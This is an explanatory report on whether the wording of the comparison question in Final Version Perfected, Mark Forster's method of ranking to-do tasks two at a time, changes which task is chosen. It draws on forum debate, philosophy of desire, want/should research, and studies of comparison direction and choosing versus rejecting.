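# Question wording in pairwise choice between tasks

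## Ranking tasks by comparing two at a time

Pairwise comparison is a way of ordering a set of things by judging them two at a time. Someone with a long to-do list can use it to find the next thing to do by choosing between two tasks, then comparing the winner with another task. Each decision answers a comparison question, such as "Which of these do I want to do more?" or "Which of these is the better thing to do?" The question sets the criterion, or standard, that the chooser applies, such as desire, merit or endorsement. Endorsement is the judgement that a task is the one to do, all things considered, whether or not the chooser desires it. People who pick their tasks this way disagree about how much the question matters, and in particular about whether a different question would lead them to choose a different task.

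The disagreement is about how to phrase the question in Final Version Perfected (FVP), a method for working through a task list by repeatedly comparing two tasks. Mark Forster (2015) set out the rules on his time-management blog in *The Final Version Perfected (FVP) Instructions*, after years of revising similar systems with his readers' help. Will Bradshaw (2020), a keen user of the method, described it in *Final Version Perfected* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. The disagreement began in the comments on that post.

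### Why pairs

The simplest reason to compare tasks in pairs is that it saves work. Comparing every task on a list of *n* with every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Finding only the top task takes *n* − 1, because the chooser can go down the list comparing each task with the current winner. In a comment under the 2020 post *Which is the Best System?*, Forster put his own list at about 80 unfinished tasks. Comparing all the pairs on a list of 80 would take 3,160 decisions, while finding the top task takes 79. More efficient sorting methods need fewer than 3,160, but none can guarantee a complete order in fewer than 395, and most of that order would go unused because the list will change by the next day.

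The saving depends on the assumption that preferences are transitive, meaning that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Otherwise, the winner of a chain of comparisons might lose to a task it was never compared with. The chooser's preferences also have to stay the same while the marks on the list are in use. Bradshaw concedes that real preferences probably aren't quite transitive, hopes that they come close enough, and seldom keeps one set of marks for longer than a day.

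His other reason is psychological. On a long list of small, rewarding chores, he easily skips past the one important and unpleasant task. He finds it much harder to skip when he has to compare it with each chore separately. He also finds a string of small decisions easier than one large one. This is one user's experience, without measurements. In the comments under his post, a procrastination coach reported seeing similar methods lose their effect as people began to avoid the method itself or stopped adding dreaded tasks to the list. Bradshaw replied that he had not started leaving tasks off, but that the effect on difficult tasks may have faded somewhat for him as the routine became familiar.

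### The procedure

FVP needs a single list and a pen.

1. Write down all the tasks in any order and mark the first one without doing it. It is now the benchmark task, the one in the lead.
2. Go down the list. At each later task, the challenger, ask "What do I want to do more than *x*?", where *x* is the benchmark task.
3. If the challenger wins, mark it. It becomes the benchmark for everything below it. If it loses, leave it unmarked and move on.
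4. At the bottom of the list, do the last marked task. Forster asks only for some work on it; an unfinished task goes back on at the end of the list.
5. Return to the marked task before it, which is now the benchmark again, and resume scanning from just below the task just done. Carry on from step 3.

Bradshaw illustrates the steps well with a short list of tasks. Without one joke item (saving the world), the list is "buy milk", "finish term paper", "play video games", "work out" and "walk the dog". He marks "buy milk" and starts down the list.

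| Challenger | Benchmark | Wants it more? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish term paper | Buy milk | Yes: the paper is due today | Marks the paper |
| Play video games | Finish term paper | No | Moves on |
| Work out | Finish term paper | Yes: if he puts it off he won't do it | Marks the workout |
| Walk the dog | Work out | No: the dog can wait until evening | End of list; he works out |
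| Walk the dog | Finish term paper | No | End of list; he finishes the paper |
| Play video games | Buy milk | Yes: he has worked hard today | Marks the games |
| Walk the dog | Play video games | Yes: he would feel guilty otherwise | Marks the dog; he then walks the dog, plays and buys milk |

He found the first task in four comparisons and ordered all five in seven, out of ten possible pairs. For instance, he never compared milk with the workout. He had already ranked the paper above milk and the workout above the paper, so by transitivity the workout ranked above milk.

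Step 5 avoids repeating comparisons. After the workout, the term paper is the benchmark again, and the video games sit between the two on the list. The user has already chosen the paper over the games, so only the tasks below the workout still need to be compared with the paper. Forster described FVP as based on a sorting algorithm, and told a reader who preferred to rescan from the earlier mark that this would also work but would require many more comparisons.

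In the second row, which matters most here, Bradshaw remarks that in some sense he wants to play video games more than he wants to finish the paper. He still leaves the games unmarked because, on reflection, he endorses finishing the paper. He asked himself what he wanted and answered with a judgement about what he ought to do. One such answer can change all the comparisons further down the list. If he had taken "want" at face value, the games would have become the benchmark, and the workout, which he didn't much feel like doing either, would have had to beat the games instead of the paper.

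### The argument over phrasing

Forster treats the question as part of the method. His instructions introduce FVP as an amended version of an earlier system, the Final Version, with two changes, a better algorithm and a new question. The old question, which Forster (2017) later reprinted in *Systematic Next Hour*, was "What do I want to do before I do *x*?" Although he prescribes the question's wording, the meaning of "want" is "deliberately left undefined", and any reason for wanting one thing more than another is acceptable.

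Forster has a rationale for this odd combination. He argues that a system has to balance urgency, importance and psychological readiness, and that most systems neglect readiness. A question about wanting puts readiness first. He thinks urgent tasks will still get chosen, because people generally want to do what they know to be urgent. Important tasks are less certain to be chosen, so he relies on repeated scanning to bring neglected ones to mind. He also expects the word "want" to have an effect of its own, because choosing tasks by what one wants to do changes how the whole selection feels, so that even chores seem less like chores. If he is right, an equally vague question without "want" would work less well, but he offers no comparison to show this.

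Bradshaw's post rewords the question but keeps it vague. For each challenger, the user answers yes or no to "Do I want to do this task more than the last task I marked?" Bradshaw explains that wanting might mean what would best move a project forward, what would have the worst consequences if left undone, or what would be most enjoyable. These readings can easily favour different tasks.

LessWrong's *Algorithms* index dates the post to 27 November 2020, and the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum followed on 3 December. In the comments, a reader asked why the question should not simply be whether the new task is "a better thing to do". The reader understood that Bradshaw meant "want" broadly but still felt that it had the wrong connotation, and mentioned that people sometimes start the day with whatever task is most painful to think about. People who follow that rule would not naturally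 say that they want to do the painful task more.

Bradshaw answered that Forster puts a lot of emphasis on the exact phrasing, but doubted it mattered that much. He said people could try different phrasings and keep what worked. For him the question had mostly become a wordless feeling, a mixture of desire, obligation and endorsement that he found hard to describe. By then Forster had also come to prefer working without a question. Another commenter worried that a person may be in no fit state for the "better" task, and said it is important that they can turn it down.

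The reader who proposed "better" worried that "want" lets people avoid unpleasant tasks. The commenter who defended refusal had the opposite worry, that a question about merit ignores tiredness and mood. Both worries make sense only if the two questions sometimes lead people to pick different tasks, a possibility Bradshaw plays down. But Bradshaw also suggested, in his exchange with the procrastination coach, that he could make the method work on difficult tasks again by going back to an explicit question or varying its phrasing. If he is right, phrasing has some effect, but that effect may come from novelty. Any fresh sentence would then serve, and his scepticism about the *exact* words would still hold.

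Forster's readers had been trying different questions for years. One commenter on Forster's *Change to Fast FVP* recalled that the community had tried asking which task was more wanted, which stood out more and which was more valuable. Another, summarising the variants under Forster's 2017 post, listed "What am I resisting more than this?", which is close to the rule about painful tasks and nearly reverses the original question. None of these people reports having used two questions on the same list and compared the tasks they selected, so the whole debate is based on introspection.

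### Why the answer might change

Suppose somebody made the comparison, and the term paper won when the question used "better" but the video games won when it used "want more". That result alone would not settle who was right, because an answer can change with the question for three different reasons.

The new question may mean something different. "Which is better?" is about merit, while "Which do I want more?", read literally, is about desire. A student may sincerely answer "the paper" to the first and "the games" to the second. These answers are consistent, just as one restaurant can be the cheapest and another the nearest. The student has to decide which criterion should determine how to spend the afternoon.

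The two questions may also mean the same thing and still lead to different choices. "Which task do I want to do more?" and "Which task would I rather do?" mean nearly the same thing. If swapping them reliably changed which task was chosen, that would be a framing effect, and much harder to defend, since the chooser would be responding to wording that gives no reason to prefer either task.

The third possibility is that the chooser would have wavered even if the wording had stayed the same. A student who picks the paper 80 per cent of the time and the games otherwise, independently each time, will give different answers to the same question asked twice 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the wording changed between the two askings, people would blame the wording. The chooser's situation can also change. A commenter on Bradshaw's post imagined marking three tasks, each more wanted than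 the last: playing video games, rearranging furniture and working out. After the workout, the furniture is next, but the tired chooser would now rather rest with a game, even though the question hasn't changed.

From here on, a wording effect means a systematic change in choices caused by changing the question while the two tasks stay the same. The term includes both framing effects and the effects of changing the question's meaning, but excludes random variation in choices.

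The LessWrong exchange is hard to place in this scheme because "want" is undefined. If "want" covers every reason for doing a task, as Forster and Bradshaw both intend, then "want more" and "better" mean nearly the same thing, and a reader who leans towards the games because of the word "want" is showing a framing effect. If the chooser still understands "want" in its everyday sense, regardless of the instructions, the same lean comes from a change of meaning. The reader's term for the problem, "connotation", could describe either.

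The consequences of the answer also matter. A stated preference is what a chooser reports preferring when nothing follows from the answer, while a revealed preference is what a chooser picks when it must accept the consequences, for example by doing the task. FVP produces something in between. When Bradshaw ranked the workout above the paper, he soon left for the gym. When he ranked the paper above milk, the first item on the list, he committed to very little, because a later task could still overtake the paper and Forster's rules let the user scrap the marks whenever circumstances change. Someone who tries out "better" on an old list without intending to do the winning task collects only stated preferences, and may rank the term paper very high.

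## What "want more", "better" and "endorse" each ask

Whether Bradshaw could have ranked the video games above the term paper on his list depends on how he understood the question. Taken literally, "Which do I want to do more?" asks which desire is stronger. The stronger one was his desire to play, and no one can answer this question better than he can. "Which is better?" is about the tasks themselves, so other people can tell him that he is wrong. He also has to choose a standard, because a task is better *for* something, such as his degree, his health or his flatmates. Most students would probably choose importance and pick the paper. "Which do I endorse doing?" asks for a judgment that takes everything into account, including how badly he wants to play and how tired he is.

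Merit and endorsement both favour the paper here, but they can conflict. At two in the morning, a student with a fever may still think the paper the most worthwhile item on the list, yet endorse going to bed. This conflict worried the LessWrong commenter who wanted people to be able to turn down the "better" task. "Which is the better task?" suggests a ranking by importance, but "a better thing to do", the wording that Bradshaw's reader proposed, can be read as allowing for the fever. Read that way, it means almost the same as "endorse".

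Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, explained the difference between desiring and endorsing by levels of desire. An addict who wants the drug and also wants to abstain has two conflicting first-order desires. If he also wants to act on the desire to abstain, he has a second-order desire, which makes him an unwilling addict. By this account, the student endorses the paper because he wants to act on his desire to finish it.

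Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and that Frankfurt had not explained why it should count for more than the others. Watson instead distinguished wanting from valuing. A person's values are the considerations that lead to a judgement about what to do, all things considered, and some desires involve no such judgement. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit the opponent in the face with the racket without seeing anything good in it. Watson also pointed out that what people "most want" can mean what they desire most strongly or what they rank highest. "Want more" in Forster's question has the same ambiguity, since Forster does not define it.

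The two accounts suggest different ways to ask about endorsement. Following Frankfurt, a researcher would ask what people want themselves to want or choose. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), a survey of hypothetical choices, included a question of this kind: "which would you want yourself to choose?" Following Watson, a researcher would drop "want" and ask what the thing to do is.

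### Answering a different question

A chooser who regularly responds to "want" by choosing what they endorse, as Bradshaw did with the paper, will make nearly the same choices if the question uses "endorse" instead, even though the two words mean different things.

If some people who are asked which task they "want more" silently answer the endorsement question instead, they could hide much of the effect of wording. Suppose that, among people who take each word literally, 60 per cent pick the games under "want more" and 20 per cent under "endorse", a difference of 40 percentage points. If a fraction *r* of the people who see "want more" switch questions in this way, and are otherwise like everyone else, the difference shrinks to (1 − *r*) × 40 points. When three-quarters of them switch, 10 points remain. Someone who saw only those 10 points might conclude that phrasing hardly matters, which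 would be a fair conclusion about this group but wrong for a newcomer who reads "want" literally.

Experienced users may be especially prone to this. *r* is probably close to 1 among people who, like Bradshaw, no longer put the question into words. He doubts that the exact phrasing matters, but we would expect that doubt from someone who has stopped taking the phrase literally, so it is weak evidence of how "want" affects a beginner.

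The substitution can also go the other way, when someone asked which option is better answers with the one they want. For example, a tired student who would like to play can find reasons why a rest is "better". In both cases, the two wordings produce more similar choices than their meanings would suggest.

In the 2012 instructions for the Final Version, Forster slightly discouraged the first kind of substitution by having the user look for a task that he or she wants to do "(not 'must do')" before the benchmark task. Finishing a paper because it is due today looks much like a "must". The 2015 instructions for FVP omit that parenthesis, and without it Bradshaw's reading is legitimate.

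### "Before" and "more than"

FVP also replaced "before" in the Final Version's question with "more than". Both questions contain "want", but the new wording changes the comparison from sequence to strength of preference.

In a December 2023 comment on Forster's reposted FVP instructions, a reader used lunch to explain the difference between wanting to do something *before* another task and wanting to do it *more than* that task. The reader wants to cook lunch before eating it, but probably doesn't want to cook more than eat, since eating is nicer. Surfing the internet is perhaps something the reader wants to do more than eat lunch.

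If those tasks are listed in the order "eat lunch", "cook lunch", "surf the internet", the two questions lead to different first tasks. Asked what they want to do "before" eating lunch, the user chooses cooking and, unless surfing also has to come first, cooks and then eats. Asked what they want to do "more than" eating lunch, the user passes over cooking, chooses surfing and goes online. The method then leads back to "eat lunch", with nothing cooked. In practice any sensible person would notice the problem and cook, but they would then be asking what has to happen first instead of which task they want more, which is the same kind of substitution as Bradshaw's.

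"Before" can bring to mind deadlines as well as prerequisites, such as cooking before eating. The reader who gave the lunch example remembered a few times when the task they wanted more wasn't the best choice, and expected to pick urgent tasks more readily if the question used "before". This is only one person's recollection, and the same reader admitted to having used the two questions interchangeably.

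Others were no stricter about the wording. Another commenter had a copy of the instructions from March 2012 and mistook its "before" for the later, corrected wording, recalling that Forster had said the question was about timing. A third reader had to explain that the two wordings belonged to two systems. Even the 2015 text retains the older word where Forster, while explaining "more than", writes of a task that the user wants to do "before writing the report". In a forum thread, *Summarizing differences between FV, FVP, FFVP*, one user listed the new question as the difference between the systems, while a reply said FVP was like the older system except for where scanning resumes after a task. Switching systems changed both the question and the scanning rule, so even a careful user could not have told which of them had changed the choices.

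### Wants and shoulds

Psychologists have studied a closely related contrast since the 1990s. In *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing*, Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998) described a conflict within a person between what they want to do and what they think they should do. They used the metaphor of a "want self" and a "should self" to explain why people reverse their preferences when circumstances change. The rest of this report does not assume that people have two selves.

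O'Connor, De Dreu and colleagues (2002), in *What we want to do versus what we think we should do*, tested the idea in three studies. They found that people distinguish the two, that behaviour follows the want side more closely, and that the want side changes over time while the should side does not. If that holds for to-do lists, marks made with "want more" should go out of date sooner than marks made with "better". They also found that taking a want or a should perspective can change what people do, which is their closest finding to a claim about wording. Taking a perspective probably affects people more than reading one different word in a question, so a smaller effect is a sensible expectation for a task list.

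The terms got an exact definition from Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, a review of the research. It applies to two options compared with each other, and uses utility, the economists' measure of how much good something does a person. Let *u*₀ be the utility an option gives immediately and *u*ₜ the utility it gives in a later period *t*. A discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes later benefits count a little less. Option W is the want option and option S the should option if both of these hold:

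- *u*₀(W) > *u*₀(S)
- Σ δᵗ*u*ₜ(W) < Σ δᵗ*u*ₜ(S), with the sums running over all future periods

The want option brings more benefit now, while the should option brings more later. Either can be the right choice, depending on which has the larger total benefit after later benefits are discounted. For the student's two tasks, invented numbers can make either total larger.

| Situation | Task | Utility now | Utility later | Total |
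|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper due today | Video games | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Paper due today | Term paper | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Paper due in a month, student worn out | Video games | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Paper due in a month, student worn out | Term paper | 1 | 4 | 5 |

In both situations, the games are the want option and the paper is the should option, but the paper is the better choice overall only in the first. In this research, "should" refers to long-term benefit rather than a final verdict, and long-term benefit is only part of what somebody weighs when deciding what to endorse.

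The definition leaves out part of "want" as well. In *Want-Should Conflict*, Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues (2015) adopt it for its precision but concede that it overlooks the role of feeling. Other researchers define desire by the intense emotion that goes with it. A student can crave the games without expecting to enjoy them much, and "Which do I want more?" could be about either the craving or the expected enjoyment.

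Economists often explain why people choose differently for now and for later with a model by David Laibson, which multiplies all future utility by a further factor β, well below 1. Suppose β is 0.5 in the first situation in the table. When the student chooses for this minute, he values the games at 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and the paper at 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, so he plays. If he answers the same question about the same tasks today, but for tomorrow, all the utility lies in the future, so β halves both totals, to 3 for the games and 4.5 for the paper, and he chooses the paper.

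People behave roughly as the model predicts. In an experiment by Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), which Milkman and colleagues describe, people picked three films from a list of 14 highbrow and 10 lowbrow ones. Those who chose each film on the day they would rent it took significantly more lowbrow films than those who chose all three in advance. Similarly, Milkman and colleagues found in a year of orders from an online grocer that the most should-like goods generally made up a larger share of the basket when the wait for delivery was longer.

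Circumstances other than wording also affect what people choose. Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999) offered people chocolate cake or fruit salad while they held a number in memory. The cake was chosen by 63 per cent of those remembering seven digits, compared with 42 per cent of those remembering two. Khan and Dhar (2007) found that people chose fewer virtuous films, magazines and snacks when they thought of the choice as the first in a series, apparently because they counted on choosing virtuously later. A to-do list is also a series, so a student who can see the term paper later on the list may feel freer to start with a game, whichever word is in the question.

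None of these experiments changed the comparison question. Researchers decided beforehand which option was the want and which the should, or had other people rate them, and then varied the delay, the memory load or the description of the choice. The results show that desire and long-term benefit often favour different options, and that circumstances push people towards one or the other. They don't show that changing a single word in the question would have this effect. It might, if "better" makes people think about purposes and "want" makes them think about the next half-hour. Bitterly and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had described *why* they look after their health then showed a stronger preference for larger, later rewards than people who had described *how*. But the describing was a separate exercise before the choice, and it took much more effort than reading "better".

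In a study of film rentals, Milkman and colleagues had people rate 500 films on how far each was a "should" film and how far it was a "want" film, then used regression to extend the scores to a whole catalogue. They compared the scores with four months of records from an Australian online DVD rental company. Customers kept should films longer, and when they had rented a should film before a want film, they were more likely to return the want film first. The score predicted how long a customer kept a film just as well as all the film's other measured characteristics combined. So people can give different answers when they apply "want" and "should" to the same items, and the difference helps predict which items they put off. However, the raters judged films one at a time rather than choosing between them.

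Milkman and colleagues report that people favour "should" options more often when they compare two options side by side than when they consider each alone, possibly because a direct comparison makes them weigh costs and benefits. This fits Bradshaw's experience that an unpleasant task is harder to skip when compared with a single chore. If the explanation is right, FVP already favours the dutiful task under any wording because it compares tasks in pairs, so switching from "want" to "better" would make less difference.

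The evidence for this pattern is less clear than the summary suggests. In one study (Lowenthal, 1993), when people rated two candidates separately, they preferred the one with a clean record who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district. When they compared the two, they preferred the one with a misdemeanour conviction who would bring 5,000. But they rated the candidates' likeability in the first case and voted in the second. Likeability and fitness for office are different criteria, so the change of question may explain some of the reversal. The psychologist Christopher Hsee instead argues that several of the other cases arise because some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. For example, few people know whether a dictionary has a lot of entries until they see another dictionary, but they can see that a cover is torn without one.

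### Choosing one thing and expecting to enjoy another

Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2003), in *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision*, found that more people favour the option with the better price, specifications or functions when they decide than when they predict which option they will enjoy. They suggest that deciders can be too "cold", giving too much weight to things that are easy to justify. This is the opposite of giving in to pleasure, which seems to be the typical error in want/should research.

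For somebody with a task list, then, "Which would I choose?" and "Which would I enjoy more?" are different questions even when no duty is involved. The everyday sense of "want" is somewhere between choosing and enjoying. A user who treats wanting as a decision may look for reasons, and one who treats it as a prediction of enjoyment will imagine doing each task.

*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) describes a problem with such forecasts. People usually make them while comparing two options but then experience only one, so a difference that looked large in the comparison may hardly matter afterwards. A user who prefers gardening to filing because it is outdoors may soon forget that advantage once there is no filing to compare gardening with.

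Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. Respondents considered pairs of options, such as a job with more sleep and a job with more pay. Most were asked both which option they thought would make them happier and which they thought they would choose, and some answered only one of these questions.

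The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, but agreement varied widely between scenarios, as these five examples from people who answered both questions show. The first four are from the students and the last is from Denver. The student figures leave out anyone who expected to be equally happy with either option.

| Option | Alternative | Happier with the option | Would choose it | Answers disagree |
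|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting internship | Boring one that helps to get a job | 62% | 30% | 38% |
| Highly selective, isolated university | Slightly less renowned one with a good social life | 56% | 75% | 25% |
| Staying up with friends | Going to bed | 68% | 79% | 23% |
| Free slice of apple | Free slice of orange | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Getting to a concert on time | Reporting a driver who hit a parked car | 23% | 28% | 19% |

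Answers to the two questions differed most for the internships. A clear majority expected to be happier in the interesting one, but fewer than a third would take it, so the majority answer changed with the question even though the options were the same. Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit choice as a check on their method because only enjoyment seemed to be at stake, and there the answers nearly always agreed. The few disagreements went in both directions.

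The idea that "choose" brings out duty and "happier" brings out pleasure fits the internship and university questions but not the one about the late evening. In Benjamin and colleagues' wording, students who stay up will probably be tired all the next day, and students who leave will miss the fun but feel better and work better. More students said they would stay than said staying would make them happier. The concert question is similar, with slightly more people choosing the concert than expecting to be happier for it. One plausible reason is that "Which do you think you would choose?" is partly a forecast. A student may know that going to bed is wiser and still predict staying up. People may be reporting what they endorse or admitting what they will do, and the survey can't show which.

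Wording also made a measurable difference within what looks like a single idea, being "happier". In Denver, Benjamin and colleagues gave different people different versions of the well-being question. When the question was about being more satisfied with life, all things considered, 11 per cent of answers conflicted with the predicted choice, compared with 17 per cent when it was about having a happier life as a whole or feeling happier in a typical week. This difference was much smaller than the one between the internships and the fruit.

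The students also rated the options on 11 other aspects of life. Their predicted happiness explained 38 per cent of the variation in their choices, and adding all the other aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. Sense of purpose contributed most after happiness, followed by control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. A comparison question that names only one of these aspects would leave out others that people use, but for most pairs this wouldn't change which option wins.

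The people who answered only one of the two questions help with the reinterpretation problem, because seeing both could make respondents exaggerate the contrast or give matching answers to look consistent. Among those who saw both, the share favouring an option differed between the two questions by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Between separate groups who saw one question each, it differed by 7.4 points. Seeing both questions therefore probably inflated the difference, but about two-thirds of it remained when people saw only one. In the telephone survey, 92 per cent gave the same answer to both questions. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that spoken questions were harder to follow and that more people repeated their first answer as a shortcut. Someone rushing through 80 tasks has a similar reason to stop paying attention to the wording.

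The survey used only hypothetical choices, and it compared "happier" with "choose", not "want more", "better" or "endorse". It is still the best evidence here that changing the criterion changes which option wins in some pairs and barely affects the results in others.

### Which pairs should split

Suppose the chooser weighs the same few considerations in every comparison question, such as pleasure, long-term benefit and obligation, and only the weights differ between questions. A task that is ahead on all of them then wins under every question, as long as no weight is negative. Bradshaw's choice between taking his dog out and playing games came close to this by the end of his day. The dog had been waiting for hours, he needed fresh air, and he would have felt guilty about playing games instead. He should choose to take the dog out whether the question uses "want more", "better" or "endorse".

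The rule has two exceptions. First, when the question uses "before", a task can be ahead on everything and still lose to its own prerequisite, as eating lunch loses to cooking it. Second, pleasure has a negative weight in questions that favour unpleasantness, such as the one about resistance that some of Forster's readers tried.

The wordings favour different tasks when the considerations conflict. The clearest case is a pleasant task against a dutiful one, such as the games against the paper. Taken literally, "want more" should favour the games, while "better" should favour the paper. "Endorse" could favour either, depending on the deadline and the state of the student. The wordings should also favour different tasks when one task matters now and the other matters later. If the shop is about to close, buying milk wins under "before", but starting a dissertation may well win under "better".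 "Want more" could favour either, since neither task need be much fun.

The wording matters much less when both tasks are of the same kind. If Bradshaw had taken "want more" literally when choosing between the workout and the paper, he would have compared two weak desires, and his answer might have changed from one hour to the next even with the same wording. His actual reason, that a postponed workout would never happen, was about sequence, and a question with "before" would have brought it up more directly than one with "want more" or "better". Someone who tests a new question only on chores could easily see no change in the answers, and then be surprised when they do change after a video game is added to the list.

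## The direction of the question and the order of the list

A comparison question has a direction as well as a criterion. "Do I want to walk the dog more than play video games?" and "Do I want to play video games more than walk the dog?" share a criterion, wanting, but have opposite directions. Someone who prefers the walk should answer yes to the first and no to the second, choosing the walk both times. If reversing the question changes which task wins, that is a framing effect. In FVP, the question is always whether the user wants the challenger more than the benchmark, so the order of the list determines which task is the challenger and which is the benchmark.

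### Subject and referent

In the sentence "North Korea is like China", North Korea is the subject of the comparison and China is the referent. The psychologist Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that people give these two roles unequal attention. He treated each object as a set of features, and similarity as a balance between the features that two objects share and those that only one of them has:

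S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

A and B are the feature sets of a and b, f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. The first term covers the shared features, the second those that only the subject has, and the third those that only the referent has. Tversky's "focusing hypothesis" is that α is larger than β, because people naturally concentrate on the subject. Swapping the two objects then changes the similarity by

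S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β)[f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

This is positive when b's distinctive features are more salient than a's. A less prominent thing should therefore seem more similar to a prominent one than the prominent one seems to it.

Tversky tested this on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries swapped between the groups. On average, the ratings were higher when the more prominent country was the referent. The effect also appeared in a task without ratings, where people briefly saw two block letters and judged whether they were the same. They wrongly answered "same" in 17.1 per cent of trials when the letter they were checking was part of the standard letter, as F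 is part of E, and in 12.4 per cent when the standard letter was part of the one they were checking.

He expected the asymmetry to disappear if the question had no direction, as in "How similar are a and b to each other?" By the same logic, "Which of these two do I want more?" should be less prone to the asymmetry than FVP's question, although people may still choose a direction themselves.

### From similarity to preference

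With preferences, it also matters whether the neglected features are good or bad. *Comparative judgements* (1992), a working paper from the German survey research centre ZUMA, explains that people who compare X with Y go through the features of X and check whether Y has them too, so they tend to overlook features that only Y has. X should therefore do better as the subject if the features that set it apart are attractive, and worse if they are unattractive.

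The paper's first experiment, with 30 students, produced both results. When students compared their female teachers with their male ones, 41 per cent rated the women as more empathetic, but only 9 per cent did so when they compared the men with the women. Tennis did worse as the subject. When students compared tennis with soccer, 35 per cent found tennis more exciting, but 77 per cent did so when they compared soccer with tennis. Each group had only about 15 people, so one person's answer could shift a result by six or seven percentage points. The researchers also didn't know which features the students had in mind, so they could only explain afterwards why being the subject helped the teachers and hurt tennis.

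A later experiment in the paper controlled the features of two candidates for an executive job. Candidate A had five positive attributes and two neutral ones, while candidate B had three positive and four neutral. Students who compared A with B preferred A, but those who compared B with A rated the two as equally qualified, apparently because they never considered A's extra merits.

*Asking comparative questions* (Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann, 1995) showed that the effect also occurs outside student samples. In a survey about air pollution, 45 per cent of respondents named traffic as the larger source when the question compared traffic with industry, but 24 per cent did when it compared industry with traffic. The paper's four studies included 118 students and 617 adults, and reversing the question sometimes reversed the ranking. Dhar and Simonson (1992) found a similar effect in consumer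 choices, where making a product the focus of the comparison could make it more popular.

Houston, Sherman and Baker (1989) used options that shared some features and differed in others, such as two options with the same good points but different bad points, or the reverse. Hodges, in *Reasons for the Referent*, reports that in studies of this kind the unmatched features of the second option have a disproportionate influence. People read the first option and then check the second against it, which makes the second the subject of the comparison. Someone scanning a to-do list does much the same when they compare the task they are reading with one they already have in mind.

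In most of these studies the subject of the comparison also came first in the sentence, so word order could have caused the effect. Wänke (1996), in *Comparative judgments as a function of the direction of comparison*, separated the two. The direction still mattered when the referent came first and the subject last, and word order had no systematic effect. Changing FVP's question to "Compared with the benchmark, do I want this more?" would therefore probably make no difference. To reverse the direction, the user would have to ask "Do I want the benchmark more than this?"

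A small model shows when that would change the winner. Let *c* be the value of the features unique to the challenger, and *b* the value of those unique to the benchmark. Suppose that the chooser counts the subject's features in full but the referent's at 70 per cent. Under FVP's question, the challenger wins if *c* > 0.7*b*. With *c* = 4 and *b* = 5, the challenger wins (4 is more than 3.5) although it is the worse task. If the question is reversed, the benchmark wins, because 5 is more than 2.8. With unpleasant tasks, the error favours the benchmark. If *c* = −4 and *b* = −5, the challenger is less unpleasant but loses, because −4 is below −3.5.

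In this model, FVP's question favours challengers when both tasks are attractive and benchmarks when both are unpleasant. The direction of the question changes the winner only if the two tasks are fairly close in value, so it makes no difference when one is worth 5 and the other 1.

Effort also reduces the direction effect. *Comparative judgements* reports an experiment with 47 students in which half were told that accurate judgements of this kind predict social success, and the effect largely disappeared in that half. Hodges found that the effect shrank when people listed their reasons before rating the options. A user could list reasons for an important pair, but doing so 79 times to get through a list of 80 tasks is impractical.

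Comparing features takes some effort, and the working paper suggests that people who don't make the effort may decide by a single cue instead, such as a candidate's party. A fast user who looks only at deadlines might show no direction effect.

### Choosing and rejecting

Another way to reverse the question is to ask "Which one shall I put off?" instead of "Which one shall I do?" In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that these two questions often lead to different results, even though putting off one of two tasks leaves the other to be done.

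In his best-known problem, students imagined deciding which of two divorcing parents should have sole custody of a child. One parent was average in every respect. The other had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. The second parent was picked by 64 per cent of students when they had to award custody and by 55 per cent when they had to deny it. If the wording made no difference, the two figures would add up to 100, but they add up to 119.

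Shafir explained this by compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to strengths when choosing and to weaknesses when rejecting. People therefore have reasons both to choose and to reject an option with major strengths and major weaknesses. The term paper is such an option because it has a lot at stake but is little fun, while buying milk has no major strengths or weaknesses. If Shafir is right, a student might pick the paper both when asked which task to do and when asked which to put off.

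*Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems online with 1,026 people. Seven problems had two options. The table gives the share of people who ended up with the option that had more strengths and weaknesses, by choosing it or by rejecting the other.

| Problem | 1993, choosing | 1993, rejecting | 2021, choosing | 2021, rejecting |
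|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 64% | 45% | 54% | 53% |
| Holiday | 67% | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| College course | 75% | 65% | 55% | 59% |
| First lottery | 75% | 50% | 82% | 69% |
| Second lottery | 77% | 60% | 85% | 67% |
| Ice cream | 72% | 55% | 56% | 53% |
| Election candidate | 21% | 8% | 9% | 29% |

In 1993 the share was higher for choosing in every row. In 2021 that result replicated only for the lotteries. It reversed for the candidates and for the eighth problem, which had three lotteries, and the other four showed no reliable difference. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a register of replications, also lists a failed replication by Many Labs 2 (2018), a large project that found a small effect in the opposite direction.

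In the 2021 results, however, where people had a strong preference, rejecting brought the share closer to 50 per cent, from above for the lotteries and from below for the candidates. Douglas Wedell had proposed in 1997 that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between options matter more when they choose. He called this accentuation, and Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for it.

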